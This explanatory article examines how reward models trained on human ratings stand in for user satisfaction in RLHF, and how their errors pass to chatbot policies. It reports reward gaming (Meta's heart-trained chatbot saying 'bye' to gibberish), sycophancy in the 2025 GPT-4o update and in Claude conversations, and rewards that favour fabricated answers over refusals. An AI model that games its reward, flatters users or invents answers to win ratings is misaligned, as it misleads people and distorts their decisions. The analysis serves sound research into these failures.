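# Reward models as stand-ins for human satisfaction, and how their errors reach the trained policy

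## Policies, rewards and reward models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. For a board game, a programmer can write the rule that computes the reward, such as one point for a win and none for a loss. A company that trains a chatbot wants people to come away satisfied, but nobody has a formula for satisfaction. So the company usually asks people to rate some replies, fits a statistical model that predicts their ratings, and uses the predictions as the reward. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the fitted predictor a reward model. The chatbot trains on the reward model's wrong predictions as if they were right.

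Suppose someone tells a chatbot that an airline has cancelled their flight, and the chatbot has three possible replies. Reply A explains how to claim a refund, reply B apologises at length, and reply C asks which airline it was. The chatbot's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible reply a probability in a given situation, perhaps 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. A reply drawn with those probabilities during training is called a rollout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return as the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, where later rewards may count for less, and the aim of training as finding a policy with the highest expected return. In a ten-turn conversation with a reward at each turn, the return is the sum of ten numbers. Most work on language models treats one reply to one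 prompt as the whole episode, so the return equals the reward.

A modern chatbot writes its reply one word-piece at a time instead of choosing from a list of three, but the same mathematics applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the complete reply as a single action, chosen from a vastly longer list.

The true reward, $r^*(x,y)$, is how satisfied the person in fact is with reply $y$ in situation $x$. Nobody observes it, and nobody can write it down as a formula. The same problem arises well beyond chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that maximises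 the function without satisfying anybody. For text, people have tried formulas such as ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that human judges preferred summaries from a system trained on a learned reward model to summaries from one trained on ROUGE. The learned reward model is also a proxy, but it can work better than a hand-written one.

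### From ratings to a released chatbot

The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that came before ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 to imitate replies that people had written. The tuned model served as the reference policy, the policy before reinforcement learning.

About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, from best to worst. Each ranking contains from six pairwise comparisons, for four replies, to 36, for nine.

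Then Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model $\hat r$ to the comparisons. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, and the fitting procedure adjusts it until gaps between scores match people's choices as well as possible:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,A)-\hat r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. A gap of zero predicts an even split, and a gap of one point predicts that people prefer A about 73% of the time. Only gaps matter: add ten to every score and the predictions stay the same. (Where people give each reply a score from 1 to 5, one can simply train the model to predict the score.)

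Once the reward model was ready, the policy generated replies to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each reply, and an algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores, over 256,000 rollouts in total. OpenAI could then release the trained policy to its users, whose own satisfaction the training had never measured. The contractors had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may misread what the user wanted.

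Companies now repeat this loop many times. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production systems whose developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Within each round, though, the policy normally trains against one fixed reward model.

A reward model scores the rollouts because human ratings are "costly, slow, and inconsistent", as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts it. Christiano and colleagues trained game-playing and robot-control systems of a kind that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of it. InstructGPT's contractors ranked somewhere between 132,000 and 297,000 replies, about as many as the rollouts in one training run. But a single reward model served policies of three different sizes, and without it each new run would have needed its own ratings. Rollouts also arrived in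 batches of 512 from a policy that had just changed, so contractors would have had to rate a batch, wait for the update, and rate again, 500 times over.

Reward models trained on human feedback were in use before today's chatbots. In TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, a person watched a system act and scored what it did. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first methods close to the modern one, because the scores trained a reward model, which then trained the policy. Two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons in 2011. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train deep neural networks. Contractors looked at pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, and 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. Stiennon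 and colleagues applied the method to summaries, using about 65,000 comparisons, and InstructGPT followed. Since 2024, developers have also trained heavily on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics. No program can check satisfaction, and training pipelines such as DeepSeek R1's still use preference-based reward models in their last stage, alongside the checkable problems.

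### How scores change the policy

The basic update rule is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers and $J$ for its expected reward. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Each training step draws a reply, scores it, and subtracts a baseline $b$ from the score to get the advantage. If the refund reply scores 4.2 and the baseline is 3.5, its advantage is +0.7. The step then changes $\theta$ to make the reply more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage. An error in the score therefore causes a proportional error in the update.

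The baseline reduces noise in the updates. As Lambert explains, each training step uses a small number of random rollouts, so its update can be far from the average. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the probabilities of all replies must sum to one, so a push common to all of them cancels out.

Most later algorithms modify REINFORCE to fix its problems. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes made by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. PPO takes several steps on one batch of rollouts and weights each rollout by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Without a limit, these ratios become extreme as the two policies drift apart, so PPO clips them. Once a reply has become, say, 20% more probable, a positive advantage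 no longer pushes its probability up in that batch. The baseline comes from a critic, a second network that estimates the final score from a partly written reply.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, drops the critic. That saves a great deal of memory, since the critic is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO draws a group of replies to the same prompt and standardises their scores:

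$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Four replies that score 1, 2, 3 and 4 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four replies that score 2.50, 2.51, 2.52 and 2.53. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the scores, so a group that the reward model can barely tell apart affects the policy as strongly as a group with large differences in score. The effect disappears only when all the scores are identical, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for groups in which every attempt at a problem succeeds or every attempt fails.

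### The KL penalty and its solution

Developers who train on a reward model usually also charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own replies of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. With a weight $\beta$ on the charge, the objective becomes

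$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of reply, and it keeps replies close to the sort that the reward model saw when they fitted it. (Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models now leave the penalty out.)

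The objective has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Substitute this into the objective and it rearranges to $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The policy affects only the second term, which is at its best, zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the ideal policy is the reference policy with each reply's probability multiplied by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

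Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, and the reward model scores A one point higher. The odds of A against B start at 0.25, and the solution multiplies them by $e^{1/\beta}$. The probability of A rises to 0.40 with $\beta=1$, 0.65 with $\beta=0.5$, and 0.97 with $\beta=0.2$. If the one-point gap is a mistake and people like both replies equally, these probabilities stay the same, so at $\beta=0.2$ the error makes the chatbot give reply A 97% of the time.

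InstructGPT used $\beta=0.02$, at which a one-point gap in reward multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. A run of 256,000 rollouts will not get anywhere near that. For small $\beta$, the formula is better read as where training is heading than where it stops. How far to train is a separate decision. Past some point, further training leads to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

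### Bias, and five things called variance

A fitted reward model is an estimate that would have been different with other ratings or another random seed. Its bias is the error that remains after averaging over all the datasets and seeds that could have been drawn. Its variance is how much the estimates from those datasets and seeds scatter around their average.

Suppose the true satisfaction with the refund reply is 4.0 on a five-point scale. A developer fits a flexible reward model five times, each time on fresh ratings, and its scores for this reply are 3.4, 4.5, 4.1, 3.6 and 4.4. They average 4.0, so the bias is zero (taking five refits to stand for all possible ones). The variance, the mean squared distance from the average, is 0.19. A cruder model that gives extra credit for length scores the same reply 4.6, 4.5, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.6. Its variance is only 0.004, but its bias is 0.6. The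 expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 0.19 for the flexible model and 0.36 for the crude one, so the flexible model is better on that measure. But a developer typically trains the policy on only one fit. If that is the fit that scored 3.4, the policy is trained on a score that is 0.6 too low, and the other four fits do not correct it.

"Variance" in this literature can mean any of five things.

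| Quantity | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rating noise | The rating, from one person or occasion to another | The reply |
| Reward-model variance | The score of one reply, from one refit to another with new ratings or a new seed | The reply and the fitting method |
| Gradient noise | The computed update, from one batch of rollouts to another | The policy and the reward model |
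| Policy variance | The trained policy and the true reward it earns, from one complete training run to another | The training recipe |
| Reward spread | The scores of the different replies a policy gives to one prompt | The prompt, the policy and the reward model |

Rating noise is large. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while random choices would agree on about half. This noise is one source of reward-model variance, though collecting more ratings can partly average it out. Reward spread is the signal the policy learns from, whereas rating noise and reward-model variance are errors. The standard deviation in GRPO's formula is an estimate of this spread.

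Gradient noise causes the most confusion, because papers on algorithms such as PPO discuss a "bias–variance trade-off" that is unrelated to refitting the reward model. In that trade-off, as Shen and colleagues explain, a critic reduces the variance of the estimated advantages but adds bias from its own errors. Even a perfect critic would not correct errors in the reward model.

Policy variance ultimately affects the developer, and it was reported early. Christiano and colleagues found that in simulated robot tasks, training on learned rewards tended to be less stable and have higher variance than training on the true reward, though average performance was comparable. Their system fitted its reward model during the run, so variation between runs would combine differences between reward models with the ordinary randomness of reinforcement learning. The law of total variance, a standard identity,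 can be used to separate the two.

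## How well ratings, and models of ratings, stand in for satisfaction

A developer who collected unlimited ratings could still train a chatbot on the wrong scores, because ratings are an imperfect measure of satisfaction. Errors enter at three steps. A person whose flight was cancelled may find a reply about refunds useful but give it two stars out of anger at the airline. Another user who is just as satisfied may close the window without rating the reply. And a model fitted to the ratings may score replies highly for being long, when people actually liked the refund instructions in them. Collecting more ratings in the same way mostly helps with the model's errors and doesn't fix the first two problems.

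### From satisfaction to a rating

A simple description of a rating, which Janowski and Pinson proposed in 2015, adds two errors to the true reward:

$$\text{rating}=r^*(x,y)+\Delta(x,y)+\varepsilon.$$

Collecting more ratings averages out the noise $\varepsilon$ but not $\Delta$, which is a bias attached to one particular reply. Suppose the refund reply has a true reward of 4.0 and the apology 3.6, but people overrate apologies by 0.6. The apology's ratings then average 4.2, and a chatbot trained on them would learn to apologise no matter how many ratings were collected.

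Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, think this is too pessimistic, because real raters can usually pick out the best option on average. They model a rating as a distorted and noisy function of the true reward, $h(r^*,\varepsilon)$, and assume that the average rating $\bar h(r^*)$ always rises with the true reward. Under this assumption, the reply with the highest true reward also has the highest average rating, so the best policy, which always gives that reply, stays the same however much raters distort the scale. In their example, true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average rating is the square of the true reward, so a reply worth 0.5 averages 0.25 and a reply worth 0.9 averages 0.81.

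This guarantee covers the order of the replies but not the gaps between them, and a policy trained with a KL penalty depends on the gaps. With $\beta=0.1$ and two replies whose true values are 0.2 and 0.1, training on those values would multiply the odds of the better reply by $e^{1}$, or 2.7. Squaring the values shrinks the gap to 0.03, so the odds grow by a factor of only 1.35. For replies with true values of 0.9 and 0.8, squaring widens the gap to 0.17, and the factor is 5.5 instead of 2.7.

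The guarantee also assumes that each reply has a single true reward. Suppose reply A is worth 0.6 to everyone, while reply B is worth 1.0 to half the people who see it and 0.1 to the rest. A is better on average, 0.60 against 0.55. But if each person's rating is the square of what the reply is worth to them, A's ratings average 0.36 and B's about 0.51, so the policy learns to give B. When people differ in how much they like the same reply, a distortion that preserves each person's ranking can still change which reply has the higher average rating.

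Learning is also slower when ratings are the square of satisfaction. The square is almost flat near zero, so differences in satisfaction there produce tiny differences in ratings, which noise hides. Ji and colleagues prove that on some problems with squared ratings, the learned policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/4}$ in the number of ratings $n$. Halving the shortfall then takes at least 16 times as many ratings, compared with four times as many at the more usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

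Ji and colleagues' theorem giving comparisons the faster rate assumes that people compare replies by true reward, without distortion. When they put the same distortion into comparisons as into scores, the advantage disappeared. In a problem with two replies, scores needed fewer samples than comparisons as long as the noise variance was no more than 4, which is very large for a scale from 0 to 1. The case for comparisons therefore depends on people being better at comparing than at scoring, as they were in experiments that Ji and colleagues cite.

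### Ratings that never arrive

Most satisfaction goes unrecorded. At the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, describe a one-line questionnaire: "Are you satisfied with this video?" It appears on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of the questionnaires, which leaves at most one answer per 10,000 views. (Some users of the 2017 Alexa Prize chatbot also left without giving a score.)

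Having few ratings does not by itself bias the fitted model; it only raises the variance. Bias arises when people's willingness to rate depends on how satisfied they are. Suppose 1,000 people see the refund reply and 700 are satisfied, while 1,000 others see the apology and 600 are satisfied. Of those who see the refund reply, 2% leave a rating whether or not they are satisfied, giving 14 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, or 70% positive. Satisfied readers of the apology also rate 2% of the time, but the dissatisfied ones have given up on the chatbot and rate only 0.5% of the time. The apology therefore gets 12 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, or 86% positive, and looks better than the refund reply even though it satisfied fewer people. With ten times as many users, the percentages would be the same. If dissatisfied readers of the refund reply also rated only 0.5% of the time, its figure would be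 90%, and it would correctly rank above the apology, although both figures would be too high.

Kuaishou's questionnaire has a gap of this kind because it appears only after someone has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it. The delay is sensible, since an answer after one second would mean little, but it excludes people who swipe away at once, who are probably among the least satisfied. A standard correction weights each answer by one over the probability of receiving it. In the apology example, each thumbs-down would count four times as much as a thumbs-up, and the figure would return to 60%. But the developer has to know how often dissatisfied people stay silent, which is difficult because nobody has measured the satisfaction of people who don't answer.

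### Three ways to fit the model

Fitting adjusts the reward model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The usual loss depends on the kind of rating:

| Rating | Loss for one example | What the fit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| A score $s$, such as 1 to 5 | $(\hat r(x,y)-s)^2$ | The average score people give |
| A reaction, $z=1$ if present and 0 if absent | $-z\log p-(1-z)\log(1-p)$, with $p=\sigma(\hat r(x,y))$ | The probability of the reaction |
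| A choice of $y^+$ over $y^-$ | $-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big)$ | Differences between replies to one prompt |

The Bradley–Terry loss compares replies to the same prompt, so one can add a different constant $c(x)$ to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. A score of 5 for a reply about a cancelled flight and a score of 1 for a reply about income tax therefore do not mean that the traveller is happier than the taxpayer. Developers can fix the constants by convention (Ji and colleagues make the scores sum to zero), but this adds no information about satisfaction.

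The missing constants $c(x)$ don't harm the training of the policy. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes $c(x)$, and in the exact solution with a KL penalty the factor $Z(x)$ absorbs it. The constants do matter for measuring how satisfied users are overall, or for finding which topics the chatbot handles badly. Comparisons also have a benefit, because if the same person judges both replies, that person's general harshness cancels out along with $c(x)$.

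A classifier of reactions has an absolute scale, but it can attribute the prompt's effect on a reaction to the reply. For example, people who have just typed "thank you" may react warmly to almost any reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a classifier can still learn to rank replies. They took a public set of comparisons, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. The classifier's accuracy at ranking pairs was about 3% lower than that of a Bradley–Terry model, and the gap narrowed with more data. But the test was easier than predicting real reactions, because every prompt had an even chance of a 1 and so had no effect that the classifier could attribute to the reply.

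Turning people's answers into rewards also requires an assumption about how satisfaction leads to an answer, and that assumption is never exactly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much this matters when rewards are inferred from watching people act, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. In the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed behaviour produces an arbitrarily large error in the reward, though their example is contrived because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also prove that under a smoothness condition (the log-probability of each action must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters), the expected squared error in those parameters is at most a constant times the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. They found that many natural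 human biases satisfy this condition. Their theorems cover demonstrations, not ratings, so they give only moderate reason for optimism about ratings.

### Earlier estimators, and a recent one for search

PARADISE, a 1997 framework for telephone dialogue systems, estimated callers' satisfaction by predicting their questionnaire answers from a weighted sum of task success and penalties for things such as long calls. But a system has no record of what real callers wanted, so it cannot compute task success. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) trained a neural network to predict success, using simulated callers whose goals the researchers had set, and then used its predictions as the reward for a restaurant-finding system. Paid users rated the resulting policies 3.94 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.77 for policies trained with knowledge of the assigned task.

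Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, trained a reward model on five-point ratings of 200 bus-information calls. The ratings came from experts because callers' own ratings vary so much. Using the median of three experts' ratings reduces noise but adds a bias wherever experts and callers disagree, and adding more experts would not remove that bias.

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 satisfaction scores, from 1 to 5, that users gave to the AI-written summaries a commercial search engine shows above its results. Their best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the scores, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation, and were off by 1.08 points on average. Automatic measures of quality, such as relevance and faithfulness to sources, had correlations between 0.01 and 0.32.

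The best model also used what people did next, such as which results they clicked and what they searched for afterwards. These signals are ambiguous: spending more than 30 seconds on a web page counts as a good sign in ordinary search, but after an AI summary it can mean that the summary left the question unanswered, or that it made the person curious. A reward model that scores rollouts can't use these signals, because no user has seen the rollout. Among methods that used only the query and the summary, the highest correlation was 0.37. Those methods prompted a general-purpose language model not trained on these scores, so a fitted reward model might do better. Some of the shortfall must also come from noise in the scores, which no model could predict.

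### Training on hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues carried the whole procedure through with users of Meta's AI assistant, who can press on a reply and add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies. The team preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts went together more closely with people coming back. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in days 8 to 14 were 8% higher. For thumbs-up the figure was 5%. (This is a correlation, and people who already like the assistant may simply do both.)

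Han and colleagues trained the reward model, a classifier, on a million replies, 100,000 of which had a heart. Every reply without a heart was labelled 0, so a reply that delighted someone who never uses reactions got the same label as one that made a reader angry. Raising the share of replies with hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the data inflates the predicted probabilities, so the scores can rank replies but are not literal chances of a heart. On later conversations, a random reply with a heart outscored a random reply without one 85% of the time. The two replies usually came from different conversations, so the model may have succeeded partly by identifying the kind of conversation in which people give hearts.

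Han and colleagues then scored ten versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the mean scores and changes in the live rate of hearts. With only ten points, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but this is still good evidence that the classifier can rank ordinary releases by the hearts they will get. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier is safe to train on. Averages over 10,000 prompts hide errors on single replies, and a policy learns from single replies. More importantly, Meta had not optimised any of the ten versions directly for hearts, whereas a policy in training moves towards whatever scores well, including replies that score well by mistake. The correlation also concerns only hearts, so it could be just as high if hearts had little to do with satisfaction.

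The team next trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million live prompts.

| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
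| Live rate of hearts, against weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The mean heart scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live gains, but both rises fall within the live gains' 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. So the classifier still seems to have predicted hearts fairly well after this much training against it.

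The "bye" figures point to a problem with the hearts themselves. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The policy learned to say goodbye even without a pleasant conversation first. At weight 0.3 the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. A gain of 28% amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. About 99,872 of those replies still get no heart, so there is no rating to show what their readers thought.

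Han and colleagues give the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model, so its zero is arbitrary. The drop in points can be interpreted, since all versions answered the same prompts. If the gap of 0.25 points at weight 0.3 were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the reply of the version without hearts about 56% of the time, which is a modest loss.

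### Correct refusals

Han and colleagues noticed that their classifier sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

It would be natural to call this an error in the reward model, but the model may well be right about satisfaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people each rate 18 exchanges with an AI system. Some answers were correct and some were deliberately false, and for most participants the system also refused some questions. People were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals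 were rare, but not when they were frequent. A reward model with no bias and no variance, fitted to these participants' satisfaction, would teach a chatbot to make something up when it does not know. (Nobody in the experiment had to act on a false answer, and satisfaction might fall quickly once somebody did.)

Asking people whether a refusal was appropriate, instead of whether they liked it, may not help much. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of how chatbots turn down requests, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions. The way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. Ratings like these are therefore of little use for telling the refusal of a dangerous request from that of a harmless one.

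### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

Flattery raises ratings, and in April 2025 a flattering version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, reached a very large number of people. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates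 the thumbs data, so the episode does not show how much of the flattery came from them. It is better evidence that a test based on users' ratings can miss sycophancy if users reward flattery. Before launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and got good results on their thumbs ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had reacted well.

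A later study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), suggests that the pattern extends beyond one update. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Where beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. Severe cases were rare, about one conversation in 1,300. But conversations with the potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. According to the study, people who later regret following the advice may also never return to say so, which would leave the thumbs-up as the only rating on record.

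The true reward therefore depends on when satisfaction is measured. Someone who quits a job because a chatbot encouraged it may be delighted that evening and miserable a month later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it is harder to build a reward model for. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user comes back, can be much more difficult to predict from a reply than a heart reaction.

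## The 2017 Alexa Prize chatbot: one system trained on ratings in five ways

Developers can usually buy plenty of ratings from paid judges, but ratings from the users they want to satisfy are scarce. In 2017, Serban, Sankar and colleagues at the University of Montreal used both kinds to train one chatbot in five ways. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, they described the choice between these methods as a trade-off between bias and variance, and argued that a reward model reduces bias but adds some variance. They also tested all five policies on live users. Their argument is partly right, but the tests were too small to settle it and did not measure that variance.

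MILABOT competed in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for small talk over Amazon's Echo speakers. Amazon connected each user to one of the entries at random. After the conversation, it asked users how they felt, from 1 to 5 stars, about speaking with that chatbot again (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018, *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*).

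MILABOT had 22 components that could each propose a reply. Some filled in templates, some searched Reddit comments or the web, and one wrote questions word by word. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the proposals included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits" and "bye doggie". A few replies had automatic priority, such as the answer to "What is your name?". Otherwise, a neural network scored every proposal using 1,458 features of the conversation and the reply, and the policy chose among them based on these scores. *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's overview of the competition, reports that teams that built a strong selection policy saw significant gains in their ratings.

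### The five methods

1. **Crowd labels.** Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read the last few lines of a recorded conversation and scored four possible replies from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The team collected 199,678 of these labels and trained the network to predict them. The policy gives the reply with the highest predicted label.
2. **Reward model.** The team fitted a reward model to the scores that users gave at the end of their conversations. Then they adjusted the crowd-label network until its outputs were close to the reward model's.
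3. **REINFORCE on raw scores.** The policy learned from a few thousand recorded conversations. The reward for each reply was the user's final score divided by the number of turns, or zero if the user's next remark was negative.
4. **REINFORCE on the reward model.** This was the same, except that the reward model's prediction replaced the user's divided score.
5. **Q-learning in a simulator.** The policy practised on simulated conversations, and the crowd-label network supplied the rewards.

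Both REINFORCE policies learned from conversations that an earlier policy had conducted. To correct for this, the algorithm weights each update by the ratio of the reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, as PPO does. An exact correction would also multiply by the ratios for all earlier turns, but the product can become extreme (ten ratios of 2 make 1,024). The team kept only the current turn's ratio, which reduces gradient noise but adds some bias.

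The simulator reduced a conversation to one of 60 states, defined by the type and sentiment of the user's last remark and whether it was generic. At each turn the simulator drew a real conversation that matched the current state, and the policy chose a reply. The crowd-label network rated the reply between −2 and 2, and three small networks predicted the next state. Q-learning trains a policy to estimate the reward for a reply plus the discounted rewards that follow. The team tried discount factors from 0.1 to 0.5, so a reward three turns ahead counted for at most an eighth of its full value.

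Serban and colleagues use the term "reward model" only for the model of users' scores. But the simulator's rewards come from a model fitted to crowdworkers' ratings, so the fifth method also trains on a reward model. The five policies are closely related, because the last four all started from the network trained on crowd labels and the team retrained only a small part of it.

### A reward model with 23 features

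The reward model is a linear regression that predicts the user's final score from the conversation so far and a proposed reply. It multiplies each of 23 features by a fitted weight and adds the results. The team had 4,340 scored conversations and used 3,255 for fitting and 1,085 for testing. They fitted the regression five times, holding out a different part of the training conversations each time, and averaged the five predictions. This is a form of bagging, a standard way to reduce variance, but it probably did little here because each fit used on average at least 80% of the same conversations.

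On the test conversations the mean squared error was 0.96, against 0.99 for always predicting the average score, an improvement of 3%. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. (The figure of 0.99 is odd. Always predicting the average should give an error close to the variance of the scores, and Venkatesh and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.5 across the competition, or a variance of 2.25. Serban and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

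Even a correlation of 0.19 may overstate what the policy could learn from this model. Fourteen of the 23 features describe only the conversation so far, such as its length or whether the user's last remark contained a word like "stupid". In a linear model, these features add the same amount to every candidate reply's score, so they cannot change which reply scores highest. Of the other nine, two measure the reply's length and one marks replies containing only very common words. The remaining six are the crowd-label network's predictions for the reply and a marker for priority. So nearly everything the reward model could learn about whether a reply suited the conversation came from the crowdworkers' labels, which it was supposed to improve on.

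Serban and colleagues give two reasons for the weak fit. They had few conversations, and users' scores depend on much besides the replies. One misunderstanding at the end can spoil the score of an excellent conversation. Most conversations contained several speech recognition errors. A score may also depend on whether the user is a child, whether several people are taking turns with the chatbot, what they expected and what mood they are in. The team measured only one of these influences: the speech recogniser's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.05 to 0.09 with users' scores. They take this as a sign that recognition matters a great deal, but a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1% of the variation. (The recogniser's confidence may be a poor guide to its actual errors.)

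More data would have helped, but probably not by much. Venkatesh and colleagues fitted models to about 60,000 conversations, 14 times as many, and their best model reached a correlation of 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. That model also had an easier task, because it used the whole conversation and covered different teams' chatbots. The best model in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021), which studied a later Alexa Prize entry, accounted for 13.5%. Much of the remaining variation is probably noise in the scores.

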